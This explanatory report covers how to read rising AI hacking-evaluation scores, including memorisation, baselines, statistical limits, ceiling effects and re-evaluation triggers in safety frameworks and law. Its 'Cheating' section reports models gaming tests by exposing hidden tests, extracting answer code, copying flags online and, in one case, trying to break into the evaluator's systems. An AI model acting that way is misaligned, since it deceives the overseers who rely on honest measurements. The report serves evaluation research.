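The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a model with tools also earned every point it could earn without them. Opus 4.8 leads on the full score, but Terra leads on the points that required an investigation. GPT-5.5 is less than 3 points behind Luna on the full score but 30 behind on the points that required an investigation. The column may understate how well models that recalled a lot can investigate, since the points they had left to earn could be the hardest. The scores without tools also come from a single run. Still, Sol and Terra were released together and their scores without tools differ by 38 points, so release date is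 a poor guide to how much a model has memorised.

Private tasks like Irregular's only partly guard against memorised answers, because a tester who uses a developer's online service sends the tasks to that developer. Testers can also write tasks after the training cut-off, when a model's training data ends. Vals AI uses flaws collected after the period covered by CyberGym, an older benchmark. This protection is temporary, since the next model may train on those tasks.

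Live competitions provide a steady supply of new tasks, but contests vary in difficulty, so a newer model's higher score in a later contest is weak evidence that it is better. Entering the old and new models in the same contest solves this problem. Lee and colleagues' software allows this by running several agents through one team account while hiding each agent's progress from the others.

### Cheating

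AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. An unnoticed cheat makes the model look better than it is, and the way testers score the cheats they notice can cause further errors.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's tasks involve software development, not hacking, but the same difficulty can arise in any automated test. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

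| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures. This tends to underestimate the model's skill, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes overestimates its skill. Excluding them removes the tasks on which the model cheats most, and in Sol's case this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a time horizon.

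The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI derived from METR's results, a 24-fold increase would take about 19 months, so the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate more than a year of progress would. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule Sol is only about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

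On hacking tests, AISI found that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's chart:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rates of attempted cheating do not clearly rise or fall with capability. If every detected attempt had succeeded and counted as a solution, cheating would have added at most 14 points to GPT-5.4's score and 8 to Mythos Preview's. It could therefore have distorted a comparison between two of these models, but not enough to explain the largest gaps between generations. AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts, but the institute also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful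 cheating in its published results.

Other testers have found successful attempts to cheat. CAISI searched its old records and found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times by looking up answers online and o3 had done so once. No other model had, including several older ones, so the error slightly favoured newer models. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, models of several ages got credit for producing the required effect on a server without using the intended flaw.

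Copying can matter much more when a scaffold encourages web searches. Lee and colleagues report that adding a search tool to one agent raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 12.6% to 24.1%. These percentages match 68 and 130 successes out of 540, a gain of 62. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, so copying could account for the whole improvement. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

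Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, since Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder. A record of the model's actions is more useful. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that such a record can establish whether a model earned a particular flag, which statistics for a whole benchmark cannot do.

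CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes how to check transcripts for cheating at scale. Several AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution, and people check what the reviewers flag. CAISI also writes clearer rules into its prompts and, for hacking tests, limits internet access to software packages and approved websites. Blocking the internet completely would stop models from looking up solutions, but it would also stop them from consulting manuals as human hackers do, which could make them look weaker than they are.

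Testers could also include a few impossible tasks on purpose, because any success on one would have to come from cheating or a faulty grader. AISI accidentally included one when a task was misconfigured, and the model being tested tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service.

### Comparing unlike tests

Comparing two accurate scores can mislead if they come from different versions of a test. Anthropic runs 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, according to the summary page *Cybench*. That reason is unrelated to which tasks its models fail, but tasks that need complicated infrastructure may be harder than average. Scores for individual tasks would let readers compare models on the tasks they all attempted.

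Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of NYU CTF Bench's 210 tasks, including missing files. Suppose these problems made all 26 tasks unsolvable and a tester fixed them after testing the old model. A new model that solved half of the repaired tasks would gain about 6 percentage points without being any better at hacking.

A stricter grader has the opposite effect, since newer models don't get credit that older models received. When Vals AI introduced a stricter grader and cut off internet access, it reran the models and warned against comparing the results with those from the previous version. It also dropped the patching tasks that it could not grade reliably.

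To check whether a test hides differences between models, testers can easily run a simple script that uses no AI model and submit an answer they know is wrong. On the data-extraction test studied by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, such a script scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. Invented records scored as well as correct ones.

Spending limits can differ between models in a single table. Kassianik and colleagues gave most models up to $2.10 per Cybench attempt but GPT-5.4 Mini only $0.80, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 10 points lower under the lower cap. Testers may not realise that their conditions differ. CAISI had been running a software repair benchmark with internet access while others ran it offline, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

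As in Irregular's curve, people also tend to credit a new model with gains that came from a better scaffold, unless someone reruns an old model in that scaffold. The same model's score can change from one run to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% on Cybench in June and 76.2% in July with the same spending cap, so a 2-point gap between two models on that test is little evidence that one is better.

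### A checklist for charts of rising scores

1. **What changed between the points?** If both the model and the scaffold changed, look for an old model's score in the new scaffold. Without one, credit the rise to the whole system.
2. **Did every model attempt the same tasks?** If not, compare only the tasks they share. Check whether anyone repaired tasks or changed the grader in between.
3. **Were the limits equal?** Compare token budgets, spending caps, time limits and the number of attempts that count towards a success.
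4. **How often did each model refuse?** Add the refused share to the score to get an upper limit. If two models' ranges overlap, the chart cannot rank their skill.
5. **What access did the tester have?** Look for ordinary, verified and unfiltered versions of the same model. Unusually short or cheap runs suggest refusals or technical faults.
6. **Could a model have learned the answers in training?** Give more weight to private tasks and to tasks written after the training cut-off of every model on the chart.
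7. **Could it have found the answers during the test?** Check for internet access, leaked files and a review of transcripts.
8. **How did the tester score cheating?** If attempts were common, ask for the score with cheats as failures and again with cheats as successes.
9. **Did anyone adjust only some of the points?** Correcting old scores but not new ones changes the slope.
10. **Is the gap larger than chance would produce?** Look for repeated runs and a margin of error that allows for the choice of tasks.
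11. **Is either score close to 0% or 100%?** If so, the chart may show that a model improved but not by how much.

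## How should a baseline set by a weaker model be read?

A baseline is the earlier score that testers compare a new one with. If a weaker model sets it without cheating, the score shows that the model could do at least that well with a particular scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, but doesn't rule out that it could have done better. This matters most when the baseline is zero, as it is in many charts of hacking ability.

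### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 26% for ten attempts (1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 1 − 0.741) and about 45% for five (1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 1 − 0.549).

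| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For longer runs of failures, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A best guess would be lower than the limit. For example, someone who initially treated every success rate as equally likely would, after ten failures, estimate a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of success on the next attempt.

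AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten runs on the 32-step range "The Last Ones", and the model never completed the attack. That result alone is consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, close to the 30% that the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview achieved. The average number of steps completed, 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, is better evidence that the two models differed. Several older models had only five runs at the full token budget, so their failure to complete the attack is even weaker evidence of a low success rate.

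A zero over a whole suite is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the claim. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 21 tasks, the formula with *n* = 105 gives an upper bound of about 3% on its average success rate on those tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, *n* is 21, because the model might reliably solve up to 13% of such tasks and the suite might happen to contain none of them.

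Calculating a limit requires the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that, in an outside test, an early version of the model found no new exploits in a properly configured and up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain the model), but it does not give the number of attempts. Finding none in 3,000 attempts would be much stronger evidence of a low success rate than finding none in three.

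### How quickly a zero can disappear

No model had solved any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them. AISI does not give the token budget for the earlier tests, so a larger budget in the newer ones may explain part of the rise.

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump of this kind. Suppose a developer's latest model starts with 1 to 1,000 odds of succeeding at a task, and the odds double every month. The success rate is then 0.1% at the start, 0.8% after three months, 6% after six, 34% after nine and 80% after twelve. A tester who made 50 attempts after three months would have a 67% chance of again seeing no successes, even though the odds had grown eightfold.

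A model six months from success and one six years away can both score zero. Partial credit can distinguish them if the test awards it for steps that a model must master first.

### Ratios from a base near zero

When the old score is slightly above zero, as in Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, almost any later score is many times higher.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes giving Opus 4.6 access to flaws it had found in Firefox and asking it to write working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. The exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox.

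In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a new version of this test and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. The counts of 181 and 2 may come from different numbers of attempts, so their ratio of about 90 to 1 may not be the ratio of the success rates. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 categories of crash, so its success rate was 72.4%.

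The total for Opus 4.6 is less clear. *Firefox 147*, a summary page about the test, gives the model's rate of full exploits as 0.8%, which would be 2 out of 250. Anthropic may have rerun the model and again got two successes. If the two successes instead came from 500 attempts in the original experiment, the rate would be 0.4% and Mythos Preview's rate would be 181 times as high.

One or two early successes also change the ratios a lot. The table shows how several of them would change if Opus 4.6 had succeeded one time fewer or one time more. The partial-control figures come from *Firefox 147*, and the ExploitGym figures come from Cheng and colleagues.

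| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio | With one fewer early success | With one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploits | 2 | 181 | 90 | 181 | 60 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 38 | 210 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw | 15 | 157 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| ExploitGym, any flaw | 36 | 226 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The first ratio would fall to 45 if Opus 4.6 had two more successes, and it would be undefined if Opus 4.6 had none. If Opus 4.6 did have 250 independent attempts, its two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.9% (a two-sided 95% interval). Mythos Preview's rate would then be between 25 and 750 times as high. The difference in percentage points is much more stable, at 71.6 points with two Opus 4.6 successes, 72.0 with one and 71.2 with three.

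The attempts were also not fully independent, because almost every successful run used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. Anthropic therefore ran another version of the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The ratio between the two models is therefore 4 when counting distinct bugs, compared with 90 when counting successful runs.

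Both ratios are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. Mythos Preview was far more reliable, which matters to an attacker who needs one working exploit. The four bugs matter more for estimating how many flaws would become dangerous if attackers used the new model.

Removing the two bugs also raised the score of another older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected easier ones. Its first score therefore reflected a poor choice of targets as well as limited skill at exploiting them.

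### First scores from weak set-ups

A low baseline can also come from a test that gives the model little chance to succeed. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in 2024, includes tests of whether a model can find and exploit memory errors in short programs. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that would exploit the program or make it crash. It could not run the program, use tools or write out its reasoning. Meta concluded from the low scores that current language models were unlikely to greatly change how software flaws are exploited.

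Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Their system, Naptime, let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and check its answer, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt, so their results for GPT-4 Turbo separate the effect of the tools from that of repeated attempts. The table's first row gives scores for buffer overflows, and the other two rows cover more advanced memory errors.

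| Test | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Glazunov and Brand describe the improvement as up to 20-fold, because Meta had reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow test and Naptime reached 1.00. Meta's score came from one attempt, and Naptime's from as many as 20. With 20 attempts each, the improvement is fivefold, and with one attempt each, it is about 35-fold. All the plain-prompt successes on this test earned only half marks, for answers that happened to be about the right length.

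The headline improvement on memory corruption, from 0.24 to 0.76, starts from the best published score for any model. GPT-4 Turbo's own score was 0.16. Adding a tool that detects memory errors more reliably doubled its score to 0.32, even with the plain prompt. Naptime added only 0.04 when the model had a single attempt, but much more when it had 20. Some of the programs also contained an easy, unintended way to cause a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

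Naptime helped weaker models less. On the buffer-overflow test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime and 0.19 with the plain prompt, both over 20 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, but adding one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score to as much as 0.72. So even a set-up designed by experts can produce a misleadingly low baseline.

GPT-4 Turbo reached the maximum score on the buffer-overflow test in June 2024, so the test has had little room to measure progress since then. Naptime's developers moved on to real software. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The SQLite developers fixed it before it reached an official release.

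InterCode-CTF, the collection of high-school challenges that Wei and colleagues used, has a similar history. *InterCode* (2023) introduced it as a set of 100 tasks from the picoCTF competition. In the first published result, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 out of 81, and EnIGMA, a specialised system, solved 72 out of 100.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade solved 81 of 85 CTF challenges with fairly simple methods. Their first agent design allowed ten turns per attempt, remembered only the last five and cut each output to 500 characters. Some agents found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers then gave the agents more turns, a full history, common security tools and a prompt that made them reason before acting.

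| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 1 | 26 |
| Basic design | 10 | 43 |
| Improved design, GPT-4o plans | 5 | 79 |
| Improved design, o1-preview plans | 5 | 81 |

The rise from 43 to 79 is the best measure of what the new design achieved, because the model was the same and the better result came from half as many attempts. In the first and last rows, the number of attempts also changed, and in the last row a second model did the planning. Removing any one of five improvements from the final design reduced the number of tasks solved by between three and eight, so no single improvement explains the gain.

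The comparison with EnIGMA is less clear, because Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks that they considered unsolvable in their environment. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes are 85% of the remaining tasks. If it solved all 15, the figure is 67%. The improved design's 95% is higher in both cases, but the margin could be anywhere from 10 to 28 points.

Some answers may also have come from memory. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those nine tasks took only one or two turns, so they may have been easy. If nine of the final design's successes came from memory, it would still have solved 72 of the 85 tasks, or 85%, without memory.

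Turtayev and colleagues declared the test saturated in December 2024, meaning it had no room left to show improvement. It is still useful for much weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it to test small language models that people can run on their own computers.

These histories do not mean that every low first score understates a model's capability. An underestimate is especially plausible if the model was allowed only one reply, could not test its answer, or often ran out of turns while still making progress.

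### Fixed and moving references

Developers often compare a new model with the one it replaces. A series of such comparisons can miss a large change. Suppose each release in a model line scores 4 points higher than the last, and each score has a standard error of 3 points:

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | – | – |
| 2 | 24% | 4 points | 4 points |
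| 3 | 28% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 32% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 36% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 6 | 40% | 4 points | 20 points |

If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so the difference must exceed 8.3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A tester who compares each release only with the previous one will report five insignificant changes, while one who compares each release with the first will find a significant gain from the fourth release onwards and a doubled score by the sixth.

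The fixed reference has the opposite weakness, because comparing against it cannot show whether the latest update added anything. After the fourth release, every later model would beat the first by a significant margin even if progress stopped. Testers need both comparisons, whichever model is the legal reference under a safety rule.

Anthropic's Firefox test provides a real series of results across models. The figures for the two newest models come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the same 250 attempts.

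| Model | Full exploits | Success rate | Gain over the previous Mythos model | Gain over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% | – | 71.6 points |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% | 16.0 points | 87.6 points |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% | 9.6 points | 97.2 points |

The last column assumes that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 attempts. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1's improvement over Mythos 5 small and its improvement over Claude Opus 5 significant. Mythos 5.1's score is 9.6 points above that of Mythos 5 and 45.6 points above that of Opus 5, which produced 131 exploits.

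The gains between successive Mythos models shrink in percentage points, but the odds of success rose 2.9-fold from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and 6.4-fold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. The 6.4-fold figure is imprecise because Mythos 5.1 failed only five times. Even so, the smaller percentage-point gains do not mean that progress slowed.

A reference can also move because a competitor releases a better model. AISI found that open-weight models lagged four to five months behind closed models from February 2026 or earlier. It warns that this result does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

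### When the new score reaches the ceiling

A baseline near zero can exaggerate a gain, and a new score near the maximum can hide one. Suppose an old model solves 25 of the 50 tasks in a test and a new model solves all 50, a lead of 25 tasks. If the tester adds 50 harder tasks that the old model cannot solve, the new model might solve 5 of them or 45. Its lead would then be 30 tasks or 70, so the original 25 was only a lower bound.

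In the extreme case, the older model already solves every task, so the benchmark can't measure any improvement. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic runs, so the measured gain was zero. Yet on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

The formula for a run of failures also works for a run of successes. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its Cybench attempts. With 95% confidence, its average success rate on those tasks is above 99% and, if the 35 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, it could reliably solve at least 92% of all such tasks. Neither figure applies to harder tasks.

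Whether scores reach a ceiling can depend on what the test counts as success. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 by 36 points on full exploits, but by only 2.8 points (90.0% to 87.2%) when partial control also counted. Both models scored close to the maximum on this easier measure, so it revealed little about the difference between them.

The effective ceiling can also be below 100%, because some tasks are broken or impossible. Anthropic has retired CyberGym because of saturation, although Mythos 5 scored only 83.8% on it. It is hard to tell when a test is saturated. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 was already close to solving every CyberGym task in late 2025, but the newer Opus 4.6 scored only 67% with one attempt per task. The earlier claim may have been based on repeated attempts.

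Grading errors also matter more when scores are close to 100%. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that some Cybench scores may differ from those it published earlier because it found correct answers that had been marked wrong. If a model solves 98% of tasks and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers, about half of its recorded failures are grading errors.

Testers can keep measuring by making the test harder, as Anthropic did when it removed the two easiest Firefox bugs. They should also run some of the old models on the harder version. Models that score between roughly 20% and 80% on both versions are especially useful, because floor and ceiling effects don't distort their results.

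### Models, experts and people with the internet

An earlier model is only one possible baseline. A new model can far exceed it and still do worse than a competent person. Three kinds of baseline answer different questions:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model in the same set-up | Have models improved? | Both models may be harmless, or both dangerous |
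| Human experts | Can the model do work that requires scarce skills? | The answer depends on which experts take part and how long they have |
| People with internet access alone | How much does the model add to what people can already do? | The answer depends on the participants' skills and requires many of them |

In an invented test of 100 tasks, an old model solves 10, a new model solves 40, and experts solve 80. Novices with only internet access solve 30, and similar novices who can also use the new model solve 45. The new model solves four times as many tasks as the old one and half as many as the experts, and it raises the novices' score by 15 points. A headline could truthfully use any of these results. The 15-point gain matters most for judging the risk from unskilled attackers. The model's score of 40 could overstate that risk, because novices could already solve 30 tasks without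 it.

Human baselines are uncertain too. AISI points out that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed. Cybench's first-solve times show what an exceptionally fast team can do. An ordinary professional would probably take longer, so a model that matched one would look slow against those times.

The internet-only baseline is particularly important for known flaws, because attackers may find instructions online. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when exploiting known flaws in Linux. If a weaker model failed on the same flaw, the exploit would look like a new capability, even though someone with a search engine could have found the same walkthrough. That person would still have needed the skill to use it.

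Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests the model can greatly help people without security expertise. But the post describes no comparison group of engineers with only the internet, and engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people. A controlled study would randomly assign similar people to work with or without the model, with the same tasks, internet access and time. The group without the model should have no access to other AI tools, including those built into search engines. Otherwise the study would measure the gain over existing AI tools, not over the internet alone.

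## Which changes to a model trigger a new evaluation?

Developers and regulators also use earlier models as baselines when deciding whether a new or updated model needs testing. Most large developers follow a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets the thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

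Three of these frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Governments have also added rules. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter written by groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

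| Rule | New model | Updated model | Elapsed time | Better set-ups after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | If significantly more capable | If significantly more capable | Report every 3 to 6 months | No separate trigger |
| OpenAI's framework | Every frontier model it releases | If the gain is unexpectedly large | No fixed interval | Reassessment as needed |
| Google's framework (September 2025 version) | First outside release | If performance rises materially | No fixed interval | No separate trigger |
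| EU chapter | Before it goes on the market | If the case for its safety no longer holds | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yes, if the effect is material |
| SB 53 | Report at release | Report if "substantially modified" | No fixed interval for released models | No |

### What the companies promise

Under version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis at release only if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, so Anthropic decides which models qualify. A smaller update could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report, because a report may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and an update released after that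 date may have to wait for the next report, up to six months later.

None of this is compulsory for hacking, because the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. It also publishes hacking results for fairly small updates. For example, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum to the Claude Opus 4 card, has a section on cyber evaluations.

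OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not addressed by existing safeguards. This includes every frontier model OpenAI releases, any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain, and any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The rule for incremental updates is partly circular, because OpenAI has to run some tests to discover that a gain is unexpectedly large.

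The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework called for a risk assessment when a model was first released outside the company, and another if a later version of the model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1, from April 2026, reorganised the section on risk management. Google DeepMind says the framework aims to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

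### What the public rules require

Under SB 53, a change to a model triggers disclosure more directly than testing. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of the risk assessments they did under their own frameworks. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", so two companies could treat the same kind of update differently.

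The EU chapter has the broadest triggers. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A signatory completes a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It then runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses, such as a date, an amount of training compute, wider user access or a larger inference budget.

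A developer must do a full reassessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. If the developer caused the change, for example by training the model further, it must finish the reassessment before users get the new version. Anthropic would therefore have needed to reassess the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview before its partners received it, but only if the gain materially weakened the original case.

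### Gains that users obtain after release

A user who writes a better scaffold or pays for a larger token budget can make a model more capable without any action by its developer. SB 53 does not cover such gains because its reporting duty begins when a developer deploys something. The EU chapter lists new tools, more inference compute and better evaluation methods as possible grounds for reassessment, whoever is responsible for them. A public scaffold that doubled a model's success rate could therefore trigger a reassessment, provided the developer learned of it and considered the effect material.

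OpenAI commits to testing with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do and says it will reassess as elicitation improves, but sets no deadline. Anthropic's older policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms) or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, using time as a substitute for measuring their effect. An update a month after release, like the one to Mythos Preview, could easily fall short of both thresholds.

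Changing who may use a model can matter as much as changing its weights. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals fewer automated blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on CyScenarioBench with the safeguards for each kind of access:

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
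|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The same model's result rises from 8% to 68% when a customer moves from Defense Access to Red Team Access. A rule that requires a new evaluation only when the weights change would not cover this, whereas OpenAI's framework and the EU chapter both mention changes in access. Testing each type of access separately, as Anthropic did here, shows what each group of customers can use.

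### Comparison with a safe reference model

The EU chapter reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison for each risk, so a model can qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. The reference must meet three conditions:

- It has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025.
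- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to doubt its safety.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that add no material risk.
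- It has no known differences, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that would increase the risk.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers usually have this much information only about their own models. A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that its developer need not publish summaries of its safety documents. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or treat the newer model like any other.

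This arrangement depends on how well the developer tested the reference model. If weak elicitation made a dangerous reference model look safe, every clearance based on comparison with it rests on the same error. Models from before July 2025 can qualify as references without a full assessment, but they are unlikely to help clear a leading model for cyber risk, because its hacking scores would be far higher than theirs.

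A model can also meet the rule on scores because the benchmark is too easy. Mythos Preview would meet it on Cybench, where it tied with Claude Opus 4.6, despite its large lead on ExploitGym. Refusals can have the same effect. Before its testers had verified access, GPT-5.6 Sol got Cybench scores that would have made it look safer than GPT-5.5. Developers should therefore test both models in the best current set-up, without refusals, on tasks that neither model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

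Random error makes it hard to judge whether a gain is "negligible". If each score has a standard error of 3 points and a developer ignores every rise that is not statistically significant, a true gain of 5 points will be ignored about 78% of the time. A noisier test would miss the gain even more often, so this rule rewards poor measurement.

Medical researchers avoid this problem with non-inferiority tests, which require evidence that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Under a similar test, a developer that wanted to rule out a rise of more than 5 points with 95% confidence would need the new model to score at least 2 points below the reference. With more tasks and more runs, the new model could score higher than that and still pass.

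Anthropic already judges some models by comparing them with others, though its published examples concern biology and autonomy. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below its higher thresholds because the generally stronger Opus 5.5 was below them too. It reached the same conclusion about the smaller Haiku 5.5 in a similar way, and used only automated tests for that model's biology skills. Yet Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of one biology test. Anthropic looked further and found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Hacking scores are uneven too, so a model with a lower overall score may still be better at a particular kind of attack.

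### Margins for under-elicitation

A safety margin is meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous, in case the tests missed some of its ability or it improves before the next test. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would flag a model while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. It also planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still need 1.5 times as much compute to reach that level.

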